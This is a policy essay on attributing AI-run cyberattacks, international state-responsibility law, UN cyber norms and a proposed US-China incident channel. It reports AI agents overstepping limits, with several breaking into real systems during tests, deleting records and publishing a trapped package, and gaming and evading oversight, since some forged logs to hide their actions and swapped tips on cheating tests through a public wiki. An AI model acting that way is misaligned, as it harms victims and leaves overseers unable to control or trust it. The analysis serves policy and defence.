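Attackers can choose the kind of model that leaves the least evidence. The law firm Mishcon de Reya notes that Anthropic sees only the misuse of its own models, and that more sophisticated attackers may use open ones to avoid monitoring. Downloadable models are only months behind the leading ones, so these attackers give up little capability. Provider logs are therefore likely to expose careless criminals more often than well-run intelligence services, the attackers that matter most for a promise between states.

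### Intelligence from outside the network

Governments can look for evidence beyond the victim's computers. In 1998, American investigators discovered a large theft of data, which they named Moonlight Maze, from the Defense Department, NASA and several universities. They supplemented the forensic evidence with intercepted communications, human sources and overhead images of suspected buildings, which they checked for recently installed communications equipment. According to Rid and Buchanan, this outside intelligence allowed them to attribute the theft to the Russian government with reasonable certainty.

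Private companies sometimes do something similar with public sources. In 2014, a researcher at the security firm CrowdStrike linked a hacker's online nickname to a man named Chen Ping and found his photo album. A folder called "office" contained pictures of military hats and buildings, and the researcher matched the buildings to the Shanghai headquarters of a Chinese military unit.

Most of this kind of evidence still exists when attackers use AI agents, because somebody still orders the operation, pays for it and talks about it. But if two people with agents can do the work of twenty, there are fewer people who might make a mistake, boast online or defect.

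Some of the best evidence also comes from hacking. Lin mentions reports that the United States attributed the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures to North Korea partly with monitoring tools it had already placed in systems an attacker might use. Such access is itself a cyber operation. If the United States promised to stop spying on Chinese networks, it would lose one of its better ways to check whether China was keeping to the agreement.

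### A judgment with a level of confidence

Finally, analysts weigh the competing explanations, such as the four possible culprits in the Ohio case. Rid and Buchanan warn that analysts and their managers may lean toward the findings expected of them, and that this can get worse as reports move up an organization. An American team that already suspects China might treat Chinese-language comments in a script as confirmation.

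Analysts then state how confident they are in their conclusion, and their confidence can differ for each of Lin's targets. They might have high confidence about the server in Singapore, low confidence about who gave the agent its instructions, and hardly any about who wanted the attack carried out. A statement such as "we attribute this attack to China" hides those differences. Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, a German think tank, found that only some official public attributions mention evidence and only a few give a level of confidence.

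### The espionage campaign of 2025

Evidence can be uneven even when attackers use a hosted model and the provider has the logs, as in the campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. Anthropic detected the group, which it calls GTG-1002, in mid-September and spent ten days mapping its activity and banning accounts. It confirmed break-ins at only a "handful" of the roughly 30 targets.

The estimate that AI did 80–90% of the work refers to hands-on tasks such as scanning, testing weaknesses and sorting stolen data. Anthropic based it on the volume and pace of requests, which at times reached several operations per second, too fast for a person. People chose the targets, approved the move from scouting to breaking in, authorized the use of stolen passwords and decided what to take. In one example, the model spent one to four hours finding a weakness and preparing to exploit it, and a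 person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the result. In another, the model spent two to six hours going through a database, and a person then spent five to twenty minutes approving what to copy.

Anthropic was the company best placed to know what happened, and its account of the attack is detailed, but it says much less about who was responsible. Anthropic said with high confidence that the group was Chinese and state-sponsored, but it named no individual operator. *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025), a New York Times article republished in The Star, pointed out that the company's report neither disclosed how it had identified the hackers nor named the targets.

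Some details in Anthropic's report are consistent with a state attacker. The targets included government agencies and major technology companies, the operation was well-funded and professionally coordinated, and the attackers apparently handed their access to other teams for longer-term use. But a contractor selling access to a state, or to several buyers, could have done the same. The tools don't help identify the attacker, because they were overwhelmingly open-source programs that any security tester can download. The techniques don't help either, because Guru and colleagues later counted 30 of them, about as many as dozens of less dangerous accounts in their study used. The group differed from those accounts in having built software that let the agent chain the techniques together, but other kinds of attackers have since copied that approach. Anthropic therefore presumably based its attribution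 on account details or outside intelligence that it has not published.

The day after the disclosure, Lin Jian, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson, said he was not familiar with the report, criticized "accusations made without evidence" and said that China opposed hacking. He did not rebut any specific claim, but Anthropic had published no specific evidence of Chinese involvement.

The Express Tribune reported that several independent analysts also objected to the lack of indicators of compromise, which other security firms could have compared with activity on their own networks. Anthropic's September 2026 account did include indicators for several other cases, among them the Russian espionage group. Publishing them for GTG-1002 would have helped outsiders confirm the break-ins and perhaps find more victims. It would have been less useful for identifying who was behind them, because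 addresses and common tools can lead to a machine without revealing who employed the person using it.

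## When a government answers for an attack under international rules

Suppose investigators traced the Ohio intrusion to a man at a computer security company in Chengdu. Even then, the US could accuse China of breaking a promise only if the man's conduct counted as China's own. International law has rules for deciding this, and they are much older than AI.

The International Law Commission (2001), a UN body of legal experts, collected the rules in its articles on state responsibility. Courts and governments treat most of these articles as binding customary law, although the articles are not a treaty and the General Assembly only took note of them. A state commits a wrongful act when someone's conduct counts as the state's and breaks one of the state's international obligations.

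### From a person to a state

Article 4 covers state organs, which include ministries, armies and intelligence agencies, down to their most junior officials. What they do in their official capacity counts as the state's act, even if they exceed their authority or disobey orders. Article 5 extends this to people and firms outside government that exercise public powers given to them by law, such as a private company that runs a prison.

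Article 8 covers private persons without such powers. Their conduct counts as the state's if they were in fact acting on its instructions, or under its direction or control, when they did it.

Under Article 11, a state can also become responsible for an act afterwards by acknowledging it and adopting it as its own. Praise alone is not normally enough. In November 1979, militants occupied the US embassy in Tehran and took its staff hostage. The International Court of Justice (ICJ) did not find that the militants were acting for Iran when they seized the embassy. But Ayatollah Khomeini then endorsed the occupation and decided that it should continue, and the court held that this made the occupation an act of the Iranian state.

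None of these articles mentions machines. An AI agent is not a legal person, so lawyers would normally treat it as a tool and look for whoever was using it.

### How much control is enough

Courts have disagreed about the word "control" in Article 8. In the 1980s, the United States trained, armed and paid the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government. The ICJ decided in 1986 that this support did not make the United States responsible for the contras' abuses. It would have been responsible only if it had "effective control" of the operations in which the abuses happened. The court did hold the United States responsible for its own conduct, including arming the rebels. A government that supplies hackers with tools could likewise break the law by supplying them, even if the hackers' attacks do not count as its own.

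The UN criminal tribunal for the former Yugoslavia used a looser test in 1999, in the case of Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb. For an organized group with a chain of command, the judges required only "overall control", meaning that the state funds or equips the group and also helps to plan or coordinate its activities. The state need not have ordered each act. For individuals and loosely organized groups, the tribunal still required specific instructions.

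The ICJ rejected overall control as a test of state responsibility in a 2007 case about genocide in Bosnia, so effective control is the safer guide to current law. Effective control is very hard to prove for a hacking group, because a victim would need evidence of who directed a particular break-in.

### Knowing about an attack and failing to stop it

A government may also have to answer for its own failure to act. In 1946, two British destroyers struck mines in the Corfu Channel, in Albanian waters, and more than 40 sailors died. The ICJ never established who laid the mines, but in 1949 it held Albania responsible because nobody could have laid them without Albania's knowledge and Albania had not warned the ships. The judges said that a state's control of its territory does not by itself prove that it knew what happened there, but they allowed the victim state to rely more on circumstantial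 evidence because it could not investigate on another state's soil.

Due diligence is a state's disputed duty to act when it knows that its territory is being used to harm another state. The duty is attractive in hacking cases because a victim state can invoke it without proving who the attacker worked for.

The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), written by legal experts at the invitation of NATO's cyber defense center in Estonia, applies the duty to computer networks. In the experts' view, a state must take feasible measures to stop an operation from its territory that affects another state's rights and has serious adverse consequences. Most of them did not think a state had to monitor its networks for such operations. The manual is not legally binding, and governments disagree about the duty itself. In 2021, the United States told the UN that it had not found enough state practice to support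 a general obligation of this kind. China's 2021 paper on sovereignty in cyberspace includes a similar principle, but neither government has been keen to have the principle applied to itself.

### Four attackers under the same rules

The table applies each test to an intelligence officer who uses a model, a hacking contractor, a criminal who has downloaded a model, and a company whose agent breaks into a system without orders.

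| Test | Officer | Contractor | Criminal | Company's agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State organ (Article 4) | Yes, even against orders | No | No | No |
| Public powers (Article 5) | Not needed | Only if a law gives the company such powers | No | Only if the company was exercising such powers |
| Instructions or effective control (Article 8) | Not needed | Yes for break-ins that officials ordered | No | No |
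| Overall control (*Tadić*) | Not needed | Possibly, if officials also helped to plan its work | No | No |
| Later adoption (Article 11) | Not needed | Only if the government takes the act as its own | Same | Same |
| Due diligence, if binding | Not needed | Yes, if officials knew and could have stopped it | Same | Same |

The officer's case is legally simple, even if he uses an AI agent. If he told the agent only to look around and it shut down a substation, his government could not avoid responsibility by blaming the software. But it could argue that it did not intend the damage, which matters for rules that prohibit only intentional harm.

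The contractor's case is the hardest. i-Soon is a Chinese hacking company whose contracts, chat logs and price lists appeared online in February 2024. In March 2025, US prosecutors charged eight of its employees and two officers of China's Ministry of Public Security. According to the prosecutors, i-Soon's price was roughly $10,000 to $75,000 for each email inbox it broke into. They say officials requested some of the break-ins, while in others the company chose the victim itself and then sold, or tried to sell, the stolen data to at least 43 bureaus of China's intelligence and police ministries. China denies sponsoring such hacking.

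If the prosecutors are right, the break-ins that China requested count as its own acts under Article 8. Those the employees carried out on speculation, hoping to sell the files later, probably do not, even though the same people may have done both kinds in the same week. Buying the files later would not normally amount to adopting the break-ins, because a state that buys in secret does not acknowledge them as its own. The duty of due diligence fits these cases better, since a ministry that regularly buys stolen files can hardly claim not to know where they come from.

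AI could enlarge this gap in the law. A contractor that can send an AI agent against a company network for about $46 has less reason to wait for a government order. The contractor can break into many networks first and then find out which ministry wants the results.

Under due diligence, a state's duty depends on where the criminal works and which machines he uses. If he runs a Chinese open-weight model on his own computers in Brazil, he is not using Chinese territory, so China owes the victim nothing under this rule. If he attacks a Chinese hospital with a model hosted in Virginia, he is using American territory, and the United States may have to act once it knows about the attack. The duty therefore falls more heavily on a country whose companies host their models than on one whose companies release them for others to run.

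In 2026, an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government health database without orders. The US government would not answer for such an intrusion just because the company is American. It might have to answer for letting one continue, but only if it knew about the intrusion. What a company's engineers know doesn't automatically count as their government's knowledge.

### Whether the act broke a rule

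An intrusion that counts as a state's own act is unlawful only if it also breaks an international obligation. In the version of the Ohio case with the signed order, China would have carried out the operation through a state organ. Whether it would also have broken international law depends on how far sovereignty protects a computer network.

Brian Egan, then the US State Department's legal adviser, said in 2016 that remote operations against computers in another country do not in themselves violate international law. China treats sovereignty in cyberspace as a binding rule and reads it broadly. The Ohio intrusion, which damaged nothing, could still be unlawful under China's reading but might well be lawful under the American one. If China were the intruder, the American position would therefore weaken Washington's own complaint, and the Chinese position would strengthen the case against Beijing.

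A state that suffers a wrongful act can demand that the responsible state stop and repair the harm. It can also take countermeasures, steps that would otherwise be illegal, to press that state to comply. But if it has blamed the wrong state, its countermeasures are unlawful. A court is unlikely to settle the matter, because China does not accept the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice and the United States withdrew its acceptance during the Nicaragua case. In practice, each government judges for itself, although researchers have proposed an independent body to establish the facts.

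### The eleven norms of 2015

Because so much of the law is in dispute, governments have also written down what they expect of each other. The UN expert group of 2015, with its American and Chinese members, agreed on eleven voluntary norms. States should:

- (a) work together to make computer networks more secure;
- (b) consider all relevant information after an incident, including how hard it is to identify the attacker;
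- (c) not knowingly allow their territory to be used for internationally wrongful acts;
- (d) help each other to prosecute criminals and terrorists;
- (e) respect human rights online, including privacy;
- (f) not intentionally damage critical infrastructure, or impair its service to the public, in breach of international law;
- (g) protect their own critical infrastructure;
- (h) respond to appropriate requests for help when another state's critical infrastructure is under attack;
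- (i) keep supply chains secure and try to prevent the spread of malicious tools;
- (j) report software weaknesses responsibly and share remedies;
- (k) not attack other states' computer emergency teams or use their own for attacks.

Under norm (b), states should be cautious about attribution. The same 2015 report adds that an attack's apparent origin in a country may not be enough to blame that country's government, and that states should substantiate their accusations. It doesn't specify how much evidence is enough or who should see it. Ten years later, in the UN General Assembly's *Compendium of statements in explanation of position* (2025), Niger called for more concrete guidelines on attribution, with practical cases.

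Norm (c) turns due diligence into a voluntary expectation. Read literally, it does not cover a lone criminal's attack, because only a state can commit an "internationally wrongful act". In 2021, a later UN expert group said that a state should take reasonable steps within its means when it learns that someone is using its territory this way, but that it is not expected to monitor all its networks. The group also said that notifying a state does not amount to accusing it. In the Ohio case, the first notice would go to Singapore, where the rented server stood.

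Norm (f) would probably not cover the Ohio intrusion, because the agent neither damaged the network nor interrupted the electricity supply. The norm also applies only to conduct that already violates a state's legal obligations, so it adds little where the two governments disagree about what those obligations are. Each state decides for itself which of its infrastructure is critical, so an attacker may not know that the victim's government considers a company critical.

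Norm (i) is the only one that might apply to the release of a model. A general-purpose model would not fit the term "malicious tool" well, since most people who download one use it for ordinary work. A version trained specifically to break into networks would fit better.

### What Washington and Beijing accept, and where they differ

Both governments have reaffirmed the norms several times, most recently in July 2025, when a UN working group open to all member states finished five years of talks. The UN General Assembly's *Final report of the open-ended working group* (2025) repeats that the norms are voluntary and that international law, including the UN Charter, applies to computer networks. States also agreed that the norms are not meant to prohibit anything that is otherwise lawful, so they do not change the legal status of espionage.

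China and the United States disagree about what should come next. In a joint statement, China and ten other countries, including Russia and Iran, regretted the report's "misbalance" between carrying out existing voluntary rules and writing new ones, and called for work on legally binding obligations. The United States did not ask for a treaty. It praised the report for setting up practical work on the existing rules and for describing more accurately the discussions on how existing law applies. It also refused to endorse paragraphs that mentioned gender or the UN's development goals, which it called a program of "soft global governance".

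Part of the dispute is over whether the law of war applies to cyberspace. Cuba, one of the ten, argued that applying it would mean tacitly accepting armed conflict there. China expressed similar worries at earlier UN talks. American officials reply that the law restrains armies rather than encouraging them to fight. The two governments could avoid this argument with a bilateral promise not to attack power grids in peacetime, which they can make without agreeing on whether a treaty or existing law requires it.

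The report contains little on the law of state responsibility, and Australia complained that many states had wanted more. The final text records only that states expressed views on state responsibility and due diligence, without prejudice to their positions.

### AI in the UN's cyber talks

Unlike the 2015 norms, the 2025 report mentions AI. States noted that large language models had lowered the barriers to malicious activity, including through AI-generated malware, and stressed the need to secure AI systems and their training data. They proposed no norm on AI, but the existing norms apply to an attack whether or not an AI agent carries it out.

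The report also set up a permanent forum, the Global Mechanism. According to the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, it replaced a series of temporary UN cyber bodies, and states want it to focus more on practical action. It held its first full meeting in New York on July 20–24, 2026. *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*, a summary by the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), records that delegates called AI a "force multiplier" that automates the search for weaknesses and makes attacks easier for groups with few resources. Some also said that state operations, criminals and hacktivists were becoming harder to tell apart, and that governments were using proxies so they could deny involvement.

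One of the Mechanism's two working groups, which Australia and Egypt lead, deals with new technology and threats to critical infrastructure. It is the obvious place at the UN to discuss AI-run attacks, but delegates at the July meeting asked the Mechanism not to duplicate the UN's separate talks on AI. Russia went further in its 2025 statement, objecting to "splitting" the agenda into supposedly independent topics such as AI. Because the Mechanism's conclusions require consensus, a single government can keep out a norm on AI agents.

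### The cybercrime convention

The UN Convention against Cybercrime, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2024, is the only binding one of these new texts. Its members must make hacking a crime and help each other collect electronic evidence. It takes effect after 40 ratifications. It does not single out AI, but its hacking rule also covers a person who uses an AI agent to break into a network.

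China signed the UN cybercrime convention in Hanoi in October 2025. The United States, a member of the Budapest convention, did not, so the two governments favor different treaties for pursuing private hackers. They have had a bilateral agreement on legal assistance in criminal cases since 2000, so the lack of a shared convention is more an inconvenience than an obstacle to pursuing a particular gang. Neither convention would help much if a government ordered the attack, because that government is unlikely to hand over its own officers.

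Russia, which first proposed the UN convention, presents it as proof that existing law was not enough. The convention is weaker evidence than it looks, since governments could agree on a treaty about criminals partly because it did not restrict their own conduct.

### Separate talks on AI

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is the UN's main forum for AI. At its launch in September 2025, delegates focused on AI's social, economic and scientific effects and left out military ones, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*.

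The Security Council held its first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI on September 23, 2026. France, which called the meeting, argued that AI makes dangerous cyber, biological and chemical expertise easier to obtain, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Yoshua Bengio, an AI scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel, asked for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared system for reporting them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wanted secure channels through which governments and operators of critical infrastructure could share information about weaknesses and threats.

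Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons (Xinhua, *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI*, 2026). Such an agreement on hacking would be harder to reach, since many governments hack, while few admit to wanting biological weapons.

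The United States opposed global governance of AI, as it usually does, partly for commercial reasons. The Trump administration would rather set standards by spreading American technology abroad, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power*.

APEC is even further from a rule on hacking. On November 19, 2026, its leaders adopted a statement on digital and emerging technologies, but the title refers to "employment and prosperity". Two days earlier, Chen Xu, the Chinese diplomat who chaired the preparatory talks, told reporters that members had discussed the "safe deployment and responsible application of AI", according to AsiaOne's *APEC focuses on safe, responsible AI use, China's ex-UN envoy says* (2026). He spoke of an important consensus but gave no details and did not mention cyber operations. APEC is an economic forum whose members include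 Taiwan, so Beijing probably would not want it to decide when one state must answer to another.

### What a wider forum adds to a bilateral deal

A wider forum would bring in the countries that attacks pass through, which in the Ohio case include Singapore and France. An agreement between Washington and Beijing would not oblige those two countries to preserve logs or cut off a customer, though norms (c) and (h) already encourage them to help. Since May 2024, the UN has also kept a directory of contacts in member governments for requesting such help, and every six months it tests whether they respond.

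The drawback of the working group is that nearly 200 governments have to agree, and a rule on AI agents would compete with arguments about treaties, development aid and which outside experts may attend. Two governments can choose a narrower subject, keep the details private and revise a rule within months if a new model makes it obsolete, whereas the working group took five years to produce its final report.

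The two approaches can be combined. Washington and Beijing could jointly state that the norms on territory and critical infrastructure apply to AI agents. Neither would be accepting a new principle or international authority, which might make the statement easier for the Trump administration to sign. The statement still would not cover spying or pre-positioning, because the norms do not. To cover the Ohio intrusion, the two governments would have to promise to stay out of each other's power grids even when they do no damage there, which the UN has never asked of them.

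## Attacks by AI agents that nobody ordered, and the channel for reporting them

A promise by the US and China to stay out of each other's power grids would bind their governments. But in 2026, AI agents from four American companies got into real computer systems without orders from any government or from the companies. So a government that keeps its promise may still have to explain an intrusion that began on its territory.

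### The incidents of 2026

In July, OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could attack software, to help decide what safeguards they needed. The test, ExploitGym, has 898 exercises in which an agent must break into a program and retrieve a hidden piece of text, called a flag. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of these exercises had never been solved by any of its models. Agents stuck on them looked for the answers elsewhere and inferred that Hugging Face, the model-hosting company, might have them. They ran commands on dozens of its servers and copied some private data. According to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *US, China to discuss AI safety risks, cooperation on cyberattacks*, nearly 700 agents took part and some tried to hide what they had done by forging logs.

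Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself, as OpenAI (2026) acknowledged in its first disclosure. Hugging Face announced the breach without knowing whose agents were responsible, and ITPro described days of speculation before OpenAI came forward. OpenAI had missed earlier signs. One of its teams saw agents using the internet without permission in late May, and a monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

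Other OpenAI agents took over DseWiki, a mostly dormant German programming site that anyone can edit. They were apparently supposed to be doing a web research test, according to Willison's *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (2026). Over about two months they made more than 15,000 edits, using the pages to swap tips on cheating in their tests. Independent researchers called the Nightingale collective documented the activity. OpenAI confirmed it only after Reuters reported it, and unnamed employees said they had known for weeks, according to Nolan's *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (2026). Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* reprinted a statement in which the company said it had considered the episode similar to misbehavior it had already described in its research publications.

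Fortune (2026) reported that the same researchers soon found more affected websites. Blumenthal (2026), a US senator, wrote to OpenAI that the new evidence pointed to a "more sprawling and significant campaign" than the company had disclosed. However, a channel limited to break-ins would not have covered DseWiki, because editing an open wiki is not a break-in.

In the Australian case, OpenAI had asked an agent to research medical spending as part of an internal test. The agent failed to get unpublished data from one government institute, then broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the public health insurance system. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

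Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails that the government released to parliament to reconstruct what happened after the breach. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by August 12 but waited until September 10 to email Services Australia, the agency in charge. The email went to an inbox for security tips from the public, where nobody saw it for almost 36 hours. The news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese then disclosed the breach at the UN, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026).

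Anthropic found its own cases by going back through old tests. After OpenAI's disclosure in July, it reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents, which it described in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It later discovered a fourth in a set of runs that the review had missed. In all four, Claude was supposed to find a flag in a simulated network, but a configuration mistake had left it connected to the internet. Anthropic has not named the victims:

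- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target. It downloaded user data and deleted records.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a booby-trapped software package, which 15 real systems installed. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used its credentials to get into the company's database.
- An unreleased research model broke into a company's web application, then stopped when it realized that the target was real.
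- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

Meta disclosed on August 5 that one of its models had hacked another company during a cybersecurity test. A testing partner had given the model internet access by mistake, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies, also during tests.

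The table gives the dates for the cases at OpenAI and Anthropic.

| Case | Agents active | Developer understood | Victim knew | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | From July 11 | July 20 | By July 16, by itself | July 16; OpenAI's role on July 21 |
| DseWiki | From mid-May | Weeks before September, employees said | June, when moderators deleted pages | September 4 |
| Medicare portal | June 19 | By August 12 | September 11 | September 23 |
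| Anthropic's first three | From April | July 24 | From July 27, when Anthropic contacted them | July 30 |
| Anthropic's fourth | January | August | By September | September |

A government can't pass on a warning before the developer knows there is something to report. In the Medicare case, 54 days passed before OpenAI recorded the breach and another 29 before it told anyone in Australia. A rule requiring developers to report breaches quickly could have shortened only the second delay. To shorten the first, developers would have to watch their agents more closely during tests.

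### An American agent in a Chinese power company

A hypothetical case that combines details of the real ones shows why these delays could be dangerous. A Californian AI company sets its agents to practice on a simulated electricity company that has the same name as a real one in Wuhan. The agents reach the internet, which they were not supposed to do, and get into the real company's network. They copy the settings of its substations, create spare accounts and alter some logs before an alarm goes off in Wuhan at three in the morning.

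| Time since the alarm | Chinese investigators know | The American company knows | The White House knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hour | An intruder has an administrator's account and is copying substation settings | Nothing; the test seems to be running normally | Nothing |
| Three days | Commands came from rented servers in Virginia; messages in English told someone to wait, then to go; the logs have false entries | Some agents reached the internet, and staff have stopped the test; nobody has worked out where the agents went | Beijing is asking about an attack; US intelligence and military agencies say it was not theirs |
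| Three weeks | The company's explanation, and extracts from its logs that match the intruder's commands | Which agents were involved, what their instructions were and most of what they copied | The company's account, which officials have only partly checked |

After an hour, it hardly matters whose agents they are, since the engineers in Wuhan would shut out any intruder. Chinese rules in force since November 2025 give operators of critical infrastructure at most an hour to report a serious incident, so Beijing would probably hear about the intrusion on the first day. The third day is more dangerous because Beijing then has evidence that points to the United States, and the White House can truthfully deny involvement but can't offer another explanation. Hugging Face was in a position similar to Beijing's between July 16 and July 20, but it is a company and has no armed forces.

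As in the Ohio case, the copied settings and spare accounts could look like pre-positioning. The false log entries would suggest that someone was hiding something, and the messages would look like a commander's orders. At Hugging Face, for example, one agent asked the others to wait while it prepared the next step. When another agent hesitated to run unauthorized code, a third wrote "GO" and set a six-minute deadline.

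Some clues would point to an accident. Hundreds of agents getting in one another's way, as they did at Hugging Face, would be strange in a secret operation. The agents might also mention flags and test scores. But a spy could plant such words, and real attackers also tell models that their work is a test, as the group behind the 2025 espionage campaign did. The instructions in a real attack can look like those in a test that went wrong, so even the company's complete logs might not satisfy Beijing.

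Beijing would also have reason to doubt the company. In *U.S.-China AI Security Talks Need Shared Rules Not Grievances* (2026), the columnist Imran Khalid cites a June report that the National Security Agency was preparing Anthropic's Mythos for offensive cyber operations and that about half a dozen Anthropic engineers were working at the agency. If the company in the example had a similar arrangement, Chinese officials would find it hard to believe that the agency was not involved in the intrusion.

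An outside review would help, but the one at OpenAI was narrow. The reviewers, from the research groups METR and Redwood Research, had a few days at OpenAI's offices, and their review covered roughly the week of the breach, according to Nolan. The AI policy researcher Peter Wildeford said these terms made a genuinely independent investigation impossible. China would presumably ask for more access than the American reviewers got, and the company would be reluctant to give a rival government any access.

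The company's explanation might also change. In July, Anthropic described its first three incidents as closer to operational failures than to a fault in the models, because Claude had believed it was in a simulation. By September, Anthropic had concluded that the models were reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified carrying on. It also said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed. Anthropic was right to correct its first account, but a suspicious government could take a similar correction as a sign that the company had lied at first.

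### The parts of the incident channel

The incident channel from the September summit could help most around the third day of such a case, but the two governments have published very little about how it would work.

| Part | What is public |
|---|---|
| Trigger | A "serious" incident, with no definition |
| Sender | Either government, about its own side's models; no named office |
| Content | Nothing |
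| Deadline | Notice should be swift; no number of hours or days |
| Reply | Nothing |
| Companies' duty to tell their own government first | Nothing |

The national security test for triggering a report in the original American proposal depends on an incident's consequences, which neither government knows at first. The Medicare breach might not have met that test because the agent apparently saw no patients' records, yet Albanese thought the breach important enough to raise at the UN.

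A trigger based on the target would be easier to apply. Each government could report any agent from its side that enters the other's power, water, hospital or government networks without permission, even if it does no damage. This would cover the Wuhan case and a breach like the one at Medicare. It would miss an intrusion like the one at Hugging Face, an ordinary company, unless the governments added a second trigger for scale, such as the number of servers affected.

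The obvious sender of a report is the government of the country where the developer is based, which in the 2026 cases would have been Washington. Whether a model is hosted or open-weight matters less here than it does when criminals use one, because the developers were running nearly all of these agents themselves and had the logs. A Chinese developer would have the same records of its own tests, even if it planned to release the model's weights later.

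The victim's government should also be able to use the channel to ask whether an attacking agent came from the other country. Hugging Face noticed its intruders before OpenAI connected them to its tests. If only the developer's side could start a conversation, the channel would have gone unused during the days when Hugging Face most needed an answer. Governments may also learn of an incident first. On August 3, Britain's AISI told OpenAI that models from OpenAI and another lab had gone beyond the scope of a test that began on July 25.

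A first notice could give only the times of the attack, the network addresses the agents used, the accounts they created, and whether they have stopped. The recipient could check most of this against its own logs. Later messages would need to explain why the attack happened. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) argues that existing reporting systems are inadequate for this because they rely largely on public information, which leaves out sensitive records such as an agent's written reasoning.

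Governments would hesitate to share some of this. If an agent got in through an unknown flaw in widely used software, a full report would give the other government a way into every network running the same software. Washington might prefer to warn the software's maker first and send Beijing only what the power company needs to remove the intruder.

The European Union's AI Act offers a model for the reporting deadline. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office within 15 days, and the most severe within two, according to Nolan. Two days would be tight for an investigation but long enough for a developer to send a brief first notice that the agents may be its own and that it has stopped them. The deadline would have to run from when the developer first has good reason to suspect an intrusion, because a deadline that ran from the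 end of the investigation would let a company take as long as it liked to investigate.

**Reply.** The recipient should at least confirm that someone has read the message. A warning to Services Australia went to an inbox that nobody watched at night. The recipient could also promise to preserve its logs and to wait a few days before making a public accusation. The UN experts hold that a notice is not an accusation, and the two governments could likewise agree that a notice about a company's agents is not an admission of state responsibility.

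The White House can't report what a company has not told it, and as of September no US law required OpenAI to disclose such incidents. The head of the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, told Fortune that the transparency laws passed so far in the US would not have covered them. After the Medicare breach, OpenAI said in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) that it wanted to help develop practical ways for developers and governments to disclose such behavior. A voluntary arrangement is better than nothing, but the Medicare email went out four weeks after OpenAI recorded the breach.

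Before the summit, the United States suggested that AI labs in both countries should "police themselves" and share information to prevent attacks, a source told Reuters. Labs could probably warn each other faster than two governments could. But they are also competitors, and American agencies have accused several Chinese labs of copying the output of American models. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, sees the lack of a role for private companies as a gap in the plan, according to Lim and Kok's *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (2026).

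Requiring companies to tell their own government first would close most of this gap. But if officials had to approve every message, a company could not warn a Chinese power company directly, as Anthropic warned the victims in its case. The law could let a company send the victim a basic technical warning at the same time as it reports to Washington, but officials would probably insist on seeing the message first when the target is as sensitive as a power grid.

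### Earlier hotlines

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to arrive, and the two governments agreed to set up a direct line the following June. It carried text by teleprinter because leaders could misunderstand a spoken translation or answer too quickly. The agreement did not specify which events called for a message.

The hotline still proved useful on June 8, 1967, during the Six-Day War, when Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, off the Egyptian coast. The United States sent aircraft toward the ship, and President Johnson used the hotline to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, why they were flying, which Moscow could not tell from watching them. A warning about rogue agents would serve much the same purpose, but Johnson knew what his own aircraft were doing, while in the Wuhan case it would take the White House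 days to learn what had happened.

A second agreement, from 1971, is a closer precedent for rogue agents. The United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorized or unexplained incident involving a possible nuclear detonation that could create a risk of nuclear war. The side that owned the weapon also had to try to make it harmless. This duty applied to a narrow set of incidents, and both sides could recognize a nuclear explosion. A duty to report events like an unexplained login at a power company would be much broader, and the two sides could not readily tell which events it covered.

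In 2013, the United States and Russia set up three links for cyber incidents. Their computer emergency teams would exchange technical information, the centers that already handled nuclear notifications would pass on urgent questions, and a phone line would connect senior officials at the White House and the Kremlin. On October 31, 2016, the Obama administration used the nuclear centers to warn Moscow about interference in the presidential election. American officials reportedly found the reply noncommittal. By then Russian hackers had stolen Democratic emails and WikiLeaks was publishing them, and a warning could do little about an operation that Moscow had chosen to carry out.

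The American record of crisis communication with China is worse. Lim and Kok recall that after US planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake in 1999, American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. In 2001, an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near the island of Hainan, and the US ambassador's calls went unanswered for hours. The two defense ministries agreed on a direct telephone link in 2008. But when the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart. His ministry said Washington had not created the right atmosphere for talking.

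In 2023, Beijing had a working crisis line to Washington and chose not to use it. Some Chinese officials have compared such lines to a seat belt that encourages the driver to speed, because the United States may take more risks near China's coast if it can always explain itself afterwards. Beijing might still answer a call about the Wuhan intrusion, since it would want the information. It would be harder for Beijing to answer if a Chinese company's agent got into an American power grid and Washington called to demand an explanation while Chinese officials were still trying to find out what had happened.

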